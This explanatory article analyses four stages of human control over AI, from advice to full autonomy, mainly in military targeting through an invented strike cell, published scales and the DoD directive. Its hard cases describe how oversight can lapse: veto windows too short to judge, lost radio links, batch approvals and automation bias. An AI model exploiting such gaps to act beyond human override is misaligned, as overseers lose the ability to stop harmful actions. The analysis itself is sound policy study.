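# From AI-assisted decisions to full autonomy: the stages of human control and how small steps add up

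## Background: decision chains, automation and human control

Human control over AI is people's ability to understand, direct and stop what an AI system does. The degree of control varies: an organisation can use a system only for advice, have a person approve the actions it proposes, let it act while a person watches and can step in, or let it act when nobody can intervene. The same choice arises with autopilots and medical software, but governments and scholars have argued hardest about its use in war, where the action is an attack that nobody can undo.

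### A strike cell and its decision chain

In this invented example, a strike cell of two analysts, a weapons operator and an officer in charge works in a command post behind a front line. Their job is to find and destroy the lorry-mounted rocket launchers that have been shelling a nearby town. They have drone video, a radar that traces rockets back to their launch point, intercepted radio traffic and a small stock of guided missiles. One afternoon the radar detects a launch from a valley, and the drone's camera shows three lorries on the valley road. One has a canvas cover, another is a fuel tanker, and the third carries a stack of long tubes that could be rocket tubes or irrigation pipes. The analysts compare the video with the radar track and the radio traffic and judge that the launcher is under the canvas. The officer chooses that lorry as the target, the operator fires, and the drone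 stays overhead to film the result.

The cell has worked through a decision chain, the sequence of gathering information, assessing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When the action is an attack, armed forces call the sequence the kill chain. The US military splits it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains that fixing a target means working out its exact coordinates, and that the "target" step includes choosing the weapon and launch platform. No step is called "decide". Judgement is spread along the chain, which is one reason people find it hard to say where in the chain control lies.

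*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2.48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Roughly 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber was re-routed, so a force that wants to strike faster has more to gain from speeding up the early links in the decision chain than from a faster aircraft. However, speed did not make the initial sighting more reliable. Hussein survived, and US soldiers captured him that December.

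AI can be used at any step of the chain. In the strike cell, software could steer the drone's camera and pick out the frames to examine. It could label the three lorries and attach a probability to each label, or rank them as targets and suggest a missile, which could then home in by itself. In 2014 the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who helped to shape US policy on autonomy in weapons at the Pentagon, divided an attack into finer steps: acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing possible targets; aiming; selecting and ranking targets; timing the shot; homing; and detonation. Armed forces automated several of these tasks decades ago. Scharre holds that the selection of specific targets deserves the most concern, as do the US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross. In most weapons in 2014, a person still made that selection.

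But the other links also shape the decision. An officer who picks from a ranked list of three lorries has a narrower choice than one who has searched the valley, and cannot choose the right vehicle if the software never flagged it. Chains without AI can also fail this way. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in one location. He authorised them to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos made the decision and takes the blame for it, but the error reached him through several sources that agreed.

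### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed rule, while autonomy means that it can choose its actions within a task that people have set. If the operator types in the coordinates of the covered lorry and a missile flies to them, the flight is automated. If the officer instead sends a drone up the valley to search for launchers and attack any it finds, the drone has autonomy, because its software chooses which lorry to hit and when.

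The word "autonomy" means more when people apply it to each other. *Automated control and autonomy*, an engineering text on how robots could earn trust, describes human autonomy as the freedom to make choices and act on them without constraint from others. A drone that searches a valley has no such freedom. Calling it autonomous need only mean that its task is broader than the missile's.

People disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Scharre describes a common usage with three grades of complexity. Tripwires and toasters are "automatic", machines that follow more elaborate rules are "automated", and machines whose behaviour nobody could directly predict by inspecting the code are "autonomous". In 2014 his examples of automated machines included self-driving cars, which few engineers would now describe as rule-followers. The meaning of "select" in the official US definition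 is also unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, that nobody really knows whether it means more than "detect". Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, read it as selection among possible targets by some form of machine reasoning, which excludes a landmine because it just goes off when someone steps on it.

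The landmine also shows that how clever a machine is and how much control people keep over it are separate matters. It is about as simple as a weapon can be, yet once in the ground it needs no person to operate it. Scharre points out that calling a machine autonomous only makes sense if the task is named, since a vehicle may find its own route to a destination that a person has chosen.

### Advice and action

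A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but does not carry it out. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In the strike cell, a program that draws a red box around the covered lorry on the analysts' screens is decision support, while the drone that searches the valley and attacks by itself is an autonomous weapon.

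Ramos bases his argument on this difference. He grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. He would welcome such software, but he opposes letting the machine make the decision.

The difference also has legal effects. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The program that draws the red box therefore does not need the special review by senior officials that autonomous weapons get, even if it influences far more attacks than any one weapon could. The newest AI is being used in this advisory role. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites press reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing drone footage and other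 intelligence, during the 2026 war with Iran. Maven identifies possible targets, and people decide what to do about them. As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises the concern that definitions that start from the weapon may miss much of the AI used in the steps of the decision chain before and after the shot.

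### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion of human control uses three phrases about a "loop", meaning the cycle in which a system senses, chooses and acts. Scharre explained them in a presentation to a United Nations meeting (CNAS, 2015). With a human in the loop, the machine takes some action, then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but a person can intervene to stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and the person cannot intervene.

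Suppose the strike cell's software selects the covered lorry and prepares a missile. The operator is in the loop if the missile launches only after the operator presses "approve". The operator is on the loop if the software starts a twenty-second countdown and fires unless the operator presses "cancel". If the drone has flown beyond radio range and attacks whatever its software classes as a launcher, everyone in the command post is out of the loop.

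These phrases are misleading unless they refer to a particular task. Every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call it back. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, nobody controls a bullet once a person has pulled the trigger. Many guided missiles also cannot be recalled after launch, but a person has chosen what they will hit. People who worry about humans being out of the loop are usually worried about machines selecting targets, and not much about missiles flying towards targets that a person picked.

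Being in the loop guarantees little about what a person knows. Scharre describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has no image of the aircraft, only data that a computer passes on, typically from radar, together with altitude, speed, identification signals and a sense of the wider situation. The pilot is in the loop by anyone's definition, but depends on the machine for nearly all the information used to decide whether to fire.

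The loop phrases also have no separate category for a system that only advises. A fuller sequence has four stages: the AI-assisted decision, human-supervised AI, AI with human override, and full autonomy. It condenses several published scales that divide the range of autonomy differently. According to Just Security, the Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy, while academic writers mostly sort weapons into those with a human in the loop and those with a human on the loop.

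### From gun-aiming devices to trained systems

Automation in weapons predates AI. Anderson and Waxman trace it in American weapons back at least to the Second World War, when engineers built crude mechanical feedback devices to improve the aim of anti-aircraft guns. Such a device measures how far the aim is off and corrects it, which a gunner would otherwise do by eye.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes a similar progression in bombing. The Norden bombsight of the same war calculated when to release the bomb. In Vietnam, an operator held a laser on the target and the bomb steered towards the spot. By the late 1990s, the operator only had to enter coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and an area, the "kill box", within which the weapon may strike. This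 last step looks different from the others in terms of human control, although Kahn treats them all as one long evolution, which is accurate as a history of engineering. The operators who aimed the laser or typed coordinates had a particular spot in mind, whereas someone who defines a set of targets and a box may not know which object the weapon will hit.

Computers had meanwhile taken over part of air defence. In their wartime modes, systems such as the American Aegis and Patriot fire at incoming threats without waiting for approval, because a person could not approve each shot in time. Handing a task to a computer can make people safer. Kahn gives the example of the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter. Its pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer holds the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

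Those older air-defence systems run on written rules. A rule might mark an object as hostile if it is closing on the ship above a certain speed and returns no friendly signal. The same input produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. Such systems have caused fatal accidents, but investigators could afterwards follow the logic that led to them.

Nobody can write a rule of that sort for a rocket launcher under canvas. Engineers instead train a machine-learning model by showing it thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. The finished model contains no line of code that defines a launcher. It works well on pictures like those in its training set but can fail without warning on others. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on Russia or Germany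 because the landscape differs. In the strike cell, a model trained on plenty of pictures of launchers but none of farm traffic might label the irrigation pipes as rocket tubes, with a probability of 94 per cent. The analysts could not tell from that number that the training pictures had included no such lorry.

The group wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, which gives it a reason to emphasise failures, but it also credits Maven with improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors. Its point about unfamiliar conditions is a standard one, and it matters more in messier settings. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He expects them to fail in a city street, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He regards this limit as permanent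 and criticises people, including the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, who expect more data and computing power to remove it. Even if Schmidt is right, making a model more accurate doesn't settle who can check its output and who can stop it. Trained systems have already extended automation from the fairly empty sky to roads and towns, where its behaviour is hardest to foresee.

This raises the question of what the stages of control are, and how to tell which one a system has reached when the screens, crew and button may look much the same in each. It also raises the question of whether small steps between stages can add up to a large shift that nobody chose. Anderson and Waxman expect autonomous weapons to enter warfare "one small, automated step at a time". The strike cell might adopt software that labels lorries, add a ranking a year later, then a target selected in advance to save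 a minute, then a countdown for nights when launches come too fast to approve one by one. The officer in charge could have a good reason for each change without ever deciding on all four together.

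## The four stages and how to tell them apart

Most systems fit one of the four stages, depending on who selects the action, who starts it, what happens if the person does nothing, and how long the person has to intervene. Like the loop phrases, the answers apply to one task at a time. A strike cell therefore has no single stage if its drone points its own camera but cannot fire a missile without the officer.

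### The strike cell at each stage

In an AI-assisted decision (stage 1), AI supplies information, rankings or options, and a person selects the action and starts it. The cell's software labels the three lorries on the valley road and ranks the covered one first, with a probability of 81 per cent. The officer can pick that lorry, another one or none. If the officer picks one, the operator enters the target and fires. If everyone in the command post does nothing, no missile flies. Nobody needs time to intervene, because the software has started nothing that a person would have to interrupt.

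With human-supervised AI (stage 2), AI selects a specific action, which goes ahead only if a person approves it. The software picks the covered lorry, assigns a missile to it, works out the flight path and shows the operator an "approve" button. If the operator does nothing, there is still no attack, and the system sets no deadline, although the lorry may drive off. But instead of making a choice from a list, as the officer did, the operator has to find a reason to reject the choice the software has made.

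AI with human override (stage 3) selects and carries out actions unless a person stops it in time. The missile now launches at the end of a twenty-second countdown unless the operator presses "cancel". If the operator has left the room, the missile destroys the lorry anyway. The time to intervene is now a design choice, and the countdown could have been set to five seconds or two hundred.

Under full autonomy (stage 4), AI selects and carries out actions that no person can stop in time once the system is active. The drone flies up the valley beyond radio range, classifies one of the lorries as a launcher and attacks it. An officer chose the valley, and engineers chose the pictures used to train the software to recognise launchers, but they made those decisions before anyone knew which lorries would be on the road.

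The silence test, which asks what happens if the operator does nothing, separates stage 2 from stage 3. It is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because a manual or a trial run will settle it without anyone having to guess what the operator was thinking. If the operator looks away for a minute to answer the telephone, a stage 2 cell may let a launcher escape, while a stage 3 cell attacks a lorry that no person has judged to be a launcher. Tiredness, a frozen screen or confusion about whose turn it is to watch can also keep the operator from responding, and at stage 3 these lapses cause unexamined attacks instead of missed ones. Stage 3 can still be the right choice, for example when a missile is seconds away from a ship and failing to fire may kill the crew.

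Checking what happens when no one responds does not distinguish all four stages. At stages 1 and 2, nothing happens without a person, so telling them apart requires knowing who selected the action. At stages 3 and 4, the action goes ahead anyway, and the difference is whether anyone has time to stop it.

### Published scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels of automation, where engineers had talked as if a system were either automated or manual. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, then suggests one, then selects one that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out its selection if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives notice in plenty of time for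 the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether it reports afterwards: always, on request, or only if its program calls for a report. These top four levels all belong to stage 4, because a report comes too late to stop the action, though it may help someone prevent the next one.

Many later scales descend from this one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces a line from it through the levels for self-driving cars to those for AI agents. In 2014 the roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a shorter version for weapons. At level 1, a person deliberates about the target before any attack. At level 2, the person chooses from a program's list of targets. At level 3, the person approves a target that the program has selected, and at level 4 has a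 limited time to veto it. At level 5, no person has any part in the attack. Sharkey's levels fit the four stages closely, with level 1 as the case without AI.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against what it calls killer robots, used the loop phrases in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* in much the same sense as Scharre later did. The report also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop, a qualification that many later summaries omit.

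The U.S. Department of Defense defines its terms in the glossary of *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still do other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in on the target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can intervene and end the engagement. It still counts as an autonomous weapon because the directive's definition does not depend on whether anyone is supervising.

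AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or running code, now have their own scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and gets help from the agent on request. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any of it. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads, and can pause the agent but may not be able to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs sign-off for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

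| Stage | Sheridan and Verplank | Sharkey | Human Rights Watch | Department of Defense directive | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 | No category | No category | No category |
| 1. AI-assisted decision | 2–4 | 2 | No category | Semi-autonomous if part of a weapon; otherwise not covered | Operator, when asking for help |
| 2. Human-supervised AI | 5 | 3 | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Operator, when the agent proposes an action; approver, for actions that need sign-off |
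| 3. AI with human override | 6 | 4 | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Collaborator and consultant, for the agent's own tasks; approver, for routine actions the user can still stop; observer, if the off-switch works in time |
| 4. Full autonomy | 7–10 | 5 | Out of the loop | Autonomous, with no separate name | Observer, if the off-switch comes too late |

The columns match most closely for weapons, where a single attack is the obvious unit, and least closely for AI agents, which take hundreds of small actions in one task and may handle each kind differently. Engineers and philosophers also object to using levels at all.

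### Words that mislead

In the directive, the Department of Defense applies the term "operator-supervised" to weapons that can select and engage targets "without further operator input after activation", with an operator who may override them. These weapons belong to stage 3 because they fire if the operator does nothing. The term sounds like human-supervised AI, so a reader could easily think that the operator approves each attack.

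The word "autonomous" causes a related confusion. The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so an American official who talks about an autonomous weapon may mean an air-defence battery with a crew watching the screen. A campaigner may mean a drone that nobody can recall. As a result, the two could disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist.

Scales for AI agents can use the same word for different stages. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" that takes a substantial role only when a person calls on it, which corresponds to stage 1. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge of planning and carrying out the work, which mostly corresponds to stage 3.

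"Approver" is also misleading, because it suggests stage 2 when an agent at this level waits for approval only at certain points. Feng and colleagues follow one agent through all five levels as it works on the same request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the approver level, it stops for a login, access to an analysis tool and confirmation of the report's format, but it chooses by itself which datasets to download and analyse. The user therefore approves the format, which could not change the report's conclusions, but not the choice of data, which easily could.

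A summary of the five levels can leave out the observer's off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the levels but describes an observer as someone who can only monitor the agent, which would be stage 4. In the original version, an observer who notices trouble early enough can shut the agent down, so the agent may be at stage 3.

Feng and colleagues use their example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what a system is capable of. This also applies to weapons. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out an entire mission alone. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. On that account, users run the Altius at stage 2 although it could work at stage 3 or even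 stage 4, so an observer who examined only the hardware would misjudge its stage.

### Hard cases

**A ranked list with one option at the top.** The strike cell's software gives the covered lorry 81 per cent, the one with the tubes 12 and the tanker 7. As long as the officer selects a lorry and the operator enters it, this is an AI-assisted decision, however strongly the display favours one answer. If the software has already loaded the top entry into the missile, so that one click attacks the covered lorry while any other choice takes a minute of typing, the design is at stage 2. The officer can still see all three options, but the software has selected a default action and a person merely releases it. Many designs fall between these two, and no definition fixes how much extra effort turns a recommendation into a selection. The directive doesn't separate them either, because it classes both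 designs as semi-autonomous.

**A veto window of a few seconds** can be stage 3 or stage 4. It cannot be stage 2, because the system attacks if the operator does nothing. It is stage 3 if a person has time to notice a problem, judge it and stop the attack. An operator may be able to hit a cancel button within two seconds, but needs longer to look at the video, notice that the tubes are irrigation pipes and then hit the button. If the window is too short for that, the system is at stage 4, fully autonomous despite the button. No fixed number of seconds marks the boundary, because two seconds might be enough for an operator who has been watching the same lorry for ten minutes.

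Published definitions differ on how much time the operator has to intervene. Sheridan and Verplank wrote of plenty of time to stop the computer, whereas a widely used later version of their scale, by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, allows only a restricted time to veto. The Department of Defense defines the window by the damage done. Operators of its operator-supervised weapons must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which need not mean before the first shot. If a weapon launches missiles at ten lorries, one every five seconds, and its operator needs twelve seconds to react, three missiles are launched before the operator can stop it. The weapon might still meet the directive's wording if the damage from those three were acceptable. If each attack is judged separately, the first three are at stage 4 and the other seven at stage 3.

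**One approval for a batch of targets.** In the evening the officer approves twelve lorries, and the software attacks them one by one through the night. If the officer could examine and reject each lorry separately, the selection is at stage 2. The software still chooses when to fire, which the directive allows in a semi-autonomous weapon. But a bus full of farm workers may park beside the ninth lorry at 4 a.m. The officer approved an attack on that lorry as it was in the evening, and attacking it with the bus there is a new decision. The attack goes ahead by default, so for that decision the system is at stage 3 if someone can cancel the attack and at stage 4 if nobody can. The stage definitions don't specify how long an approval remains valid.

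They also set no limit on the size of the batch, though the Department of Defense does restrict what kind of group qualifies. A specific target group must be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or a particular model of tank. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Department's wording doesn't settle whether the swarm may now attack them one at a time. If the swarm can match each tank to the original sighting, the commander's selection arguably still holds. If it attacks any tank it finds nearby, the software is selecting the targets, and nobody can tell from the approval which tanks the swarm will hit.

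**A loitering munition with a set area and time.** A loitering munition circles until it finds a target. The officer draws a box two kilometres wide around the valley, sets a limit of ninety minutes and launches. The munition then attacks whatever its software classes as a rocket launcher, so the software chooses the particular lorry within the area, period and type of target set by the officer. If nobody can call the munition back, this is full autonomy. If an operator can watch its video and cancel, it is AI with human override. The directive would class it as an autonomous weapon in either case, since "rocket launchers in this box" is a class of targets. The Israeli Harpy drone could already detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

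Limits on area and time are real control, however. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from an operator. A small enough search area can also leave the munition with almost nothing to select. If the drone has just filmed a single launcher on an empty road, and the munition will search only that stretch for two minutes, the officer has come close to choosing the target. Similarly, the Department of Defense treats some homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. So the same munition might be semi-autonomous over the empty road and autonomous over the whole valley. No published definition gives the size of search area at which one becomes the other.

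**An override that depends on a radio link.** A drone lets its operator cancel any attack, but hills block its signal for eight minutes. If the drone holds fire until contact returns, it stays at stage 3. If it keeps selecting and attacking targets, it is at stage 4 until the link comes back. An enemy who can jam radio signals has every reason to do so, so a drone that keeps attacking without a link may spend most of a battle at stage 4. Its behaviour without a link is therefore a better guide to its stage in combat than its behaviour on the test range.

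Losing the link matters less when a person has already selected the target. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after the connection failed. The operator could no longer call off the attack but had chosen its target. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is harder to classify. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that a human operator is supposed to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Neither the drone's intended design nor the lack of a connection establishes whether a person chose any targets beforehand or the drone selected them after losing contact.

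### Why decision support faces fewer rules

Stage 1 software has largely been left out of the arguments over definitions because most rules, including the directive, focus on weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) examine whether it makes sense to treat the software and the weapons differently.

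In Blanchard and Bruun's account, an autonomous weapon applies a targeting decision that people have made in general terms, such as "attack rocket launchers in this valley", to a particular lorry. Decision support informs a person who makes the particular decision, by describing a situation, forecasting what may happen or recommending an action. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only during the mission. Decision support can contribute to every phase, although in 2025 its use in setting goals was still mostly an aspiration.

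An autonomous weapon that mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes will attack them unless something prevents it, but the same mistake in the strike cell's list harms nobody until a person believes the list and acts on it. This human step is the best reason for lighter rules on the list, and it also means that the two need different safeguards. Engineers and commanders can limit the weapon's target types, area and duration before launch, and can provide a way to stop it. Preventing harm from the list depends on whether the officer can challenge, correct or ignore it.

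Autonomous weapons and decision support also raise different legal questions. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand whether the attack will distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate. That judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon finds a target. An officer using decision support judges each attack as it comes, and the legal question is how far that judgement may rest on a machine's output. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. This plainly includes autonomous weapons, but it is unclear whether it includes decision support. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the article covers software that forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

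Some of the gap has more to do with history. Blanchard and Bruun trace the international debate on autonomous weapons to alarm about drones and targeted killing. The United Nations expert group that governments set up in 2016 has a mandate for lethal autonomous weapons, and has mostly treated AI as only one technology they might use. Decision support drew wide attention later, after reports that Israel had used it in Gaza and that both sides had used it in the war between Russia and Ukraine. As of June 2025, it had no multilateral forum of its own. It is also hard to regulate because the term covers software for supplies, maintenance and war games as well as software that nominates people for attack.

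The argument from indirect harm depends on how carefully the person in the middle checks the system's output. Blanchard and Bruun point to speed, which leaves less time for checking, and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. They warn that decision support could in effect become an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever it recommends. The silence test would not catch this, because nothing would happen until the operator pressed the button. The system would pass as stage 1 or 2 however little thought the operator gave the decision. Blanchard and Bruun also consider the influence of decision support on human judgement to be in some ways more complex and wide-ranging than that of autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with decision support having fewer rules.

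The same machine can sometimes operate at more than one stage. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which a person engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends on how a force configures it, what it connects to and who has to authorise its use. For example, a program that ranks targets on a screen changes category when engineers connect it to a launcher.

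Blanchard and Bruun offer governments three options: bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, set up a separate process for it, or leave it to broader discussions of military AI. Joining the existing talks would draw on a decade of expertise, but would either deal only with the software closest to weapons or give the talks too much to cover. A separate process could cover the whole subject, but would take time and might produce contradictory rules. Leaving it to broader discussions would be flexible but probably vague. Blanchard and Bruun think their comparison could justify any of these options, and recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. Their Patriot example is a reason to keep the rules for decision support closely aligned with those for autonomous weapons. If one set covered manual mode and the other covered auto-fire, a crew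 could move the same battery from one set to the other by changing a setting mid-attack.

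## Whether human control lies on a single scale

Many engineers who study automation think the four stages should not be seen as a ladder, with less human control at each step up. One strike cell might let software steer its drone and choose which video to show, while people pick every target and fire every missile. Another might search the valley by eye but let software choose the lorry and launch on a countdown. The first cell has automated the search and the second the attack, so ranking them on a single scale of human control requires deciding how much each of those matters.

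### Four functions instead of one scale

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) used four scales where the 1978 study of underwater vehicles had used one. The four scales cover acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A single system can have a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thomas Sheridan had also co-written the 1978 study, which introduced the original scale.

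The four functions follow the decision chain. On this model, the first strike cell has high automation in acquiring information and low automation in the other three functions. The second has low automation in acquiring and analysing information, and high automation in selecting and carrying out actions. One system is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as automated on every function and more automated on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. Unranked pairs are common. With just two settings for each function, manual and automatic, there would be 16 possible systems and 120 pairs of systems, 55 of them unranked.

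The model also shows a difference that the four stages miss, because they depend on who selects the action and who can stop it. Stage 1 includes both an officer who studies raw video and one who sees only three frames chosen by software. Both pick the target themselves, but software does most of the acquiring and much of the analysing for the second officer.

Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate. They mainly considered how automation would affect the performance of the people involved, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Researchers dispute how well the model predicts that performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, because the models rest on a theory of how people process information. For example, an analyst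 who doubts a label on the covered lorry will swing the camera back for another look, analysing and acquiring information at once. The four functions are therefore a good checklist for identifying what has been automated, but a weaker guide to how people will then behave.

### Role, complexity and kind of decision

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) separates the human's role, which the loop phrases describe, from the complexity of the machine and the kind of decision automated. The three vary independently. A landmine and a toaster both use a simple mechanical switch and work with nobody in the loop, so they differ only in the kind of decision automated. A landmine and a drone that hunts for rocket launchers can match on role and roughly on the kind of decision, but the drone is more complex, so an officer who knows what sets off the mine may have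 no idea what will set off the drone.

The four stages describe only the human's role. Two systems at stage 3 can differ greatly in what they might destroy and in how well anyone can predict them, so knowing that a system is at stage 3 is little help in judging whether it is acceptable.

Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, goes further and calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term. He argues that no machine will perform every military task by itself, and that people will still choose the mission and set its limits. He is right about whole machines, but as the name of stage 4 the term applies to a single task. A drone that attacks a lorry beyond radio range makes that attack with full autonomy, even though people chose the valley, loaded the warhead and will decide whether to send another drone.

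Scharre and Horowitz also point out that automation has sometimes given people more control over force. Guided weapons let an air force aim at one building, or one floor of it, where earlier forces carpet-bombed whole cities. A single scale on which more automation always means less human control cannot represent this. But guidance improves control over where a bomb lands and does not ensure that the person chose the right building. In the strike cell, a more accurate missile would be more likely to hit the wrong target, the lorry with the irrigation pipes.

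### Why engineers advised against levels

In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of advisers to the US Secretary of Defense urged the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy". After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels, the task force thought they did more harm than good because they drew attention to the computer rather than to how it worked with its operator. They also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when in practice it performs many functions at once and shares each with people in a different way.

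The task force's main complaint was that the armed services had turned levels into roadmaps, in which progress meant giving the computer its next function. This produced brittle designs that worked well in expected conditions but needed extra staff when conditions were unexpected. The task force noted that Sheridan's levels were only meant to describe what people and machines were doing at a given moment. It proposed that designers instead ask who does each mental task at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how that division changes between take-off and landing. They should also ask what each improvement might make worse. For example, software that follows a plan efficiently may make it harder for a force to notice that the plan has gone wrong.

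The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy, and thought that talk of levels fed fears of uncontrolled machines. It reassured readers that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree, which is true only if choosing a valley an hour beforehand counts as supervision. It also kept the idea of a continuum, from complete human control to delegation with high-level oversight. Its argument against levels is strongest when they are used to plan what to build next. Sheridan had in mind a use much closer to asking whether a particular attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

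Prompted by the Board's report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) give further reasons against levels in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. They quote the Board at length and agree with it, so the two works are not independent, but they add a distinction between self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because a mistake would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and his colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A drone that may attack any launcher in the valley, but whose training pictures included no farm traffic, is high on self-directedness and low on self-sufficiency.

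A single level cannot show this mismatch, which is often the reason a system is dangerous. Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels are not consistently ordinal, meaning that people cannot always say which of two actions is higher on the scale. For example, it is unclear whether software that picks a target and waits for approval is more autonomous than software that flies a drone through a storm unaided but never controls a weapon. Without a consistent order, the levels also have no unit, such as a degree or a metre, for measuring the distance between them.

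People still propose new levels, as Feng and colleagues did for AI agents in 2025. Levels can work for a single task, where the move from stage 2 to stage 3 has a definite direction. Problems arise when people use levels to compare different tasks or to describe a whole force with one number.

### Ten approvals or one plan

Suppose two officers each have ten targets to attack in one night, all selected by software. One officer studies each attack for three minutes and approves it separately, once an hour from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. The other spends thirty minutes studying a single plan for all ten attacks and approves it at 9 p.m., and the software then carries it out on the same timetable. Both officers have approved every target, so both selections are at stage 2. Scharre and Horowitz would also put them in the same category, because they count a human as in the loop whether that person chose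 an individual target or a specific group of targets.

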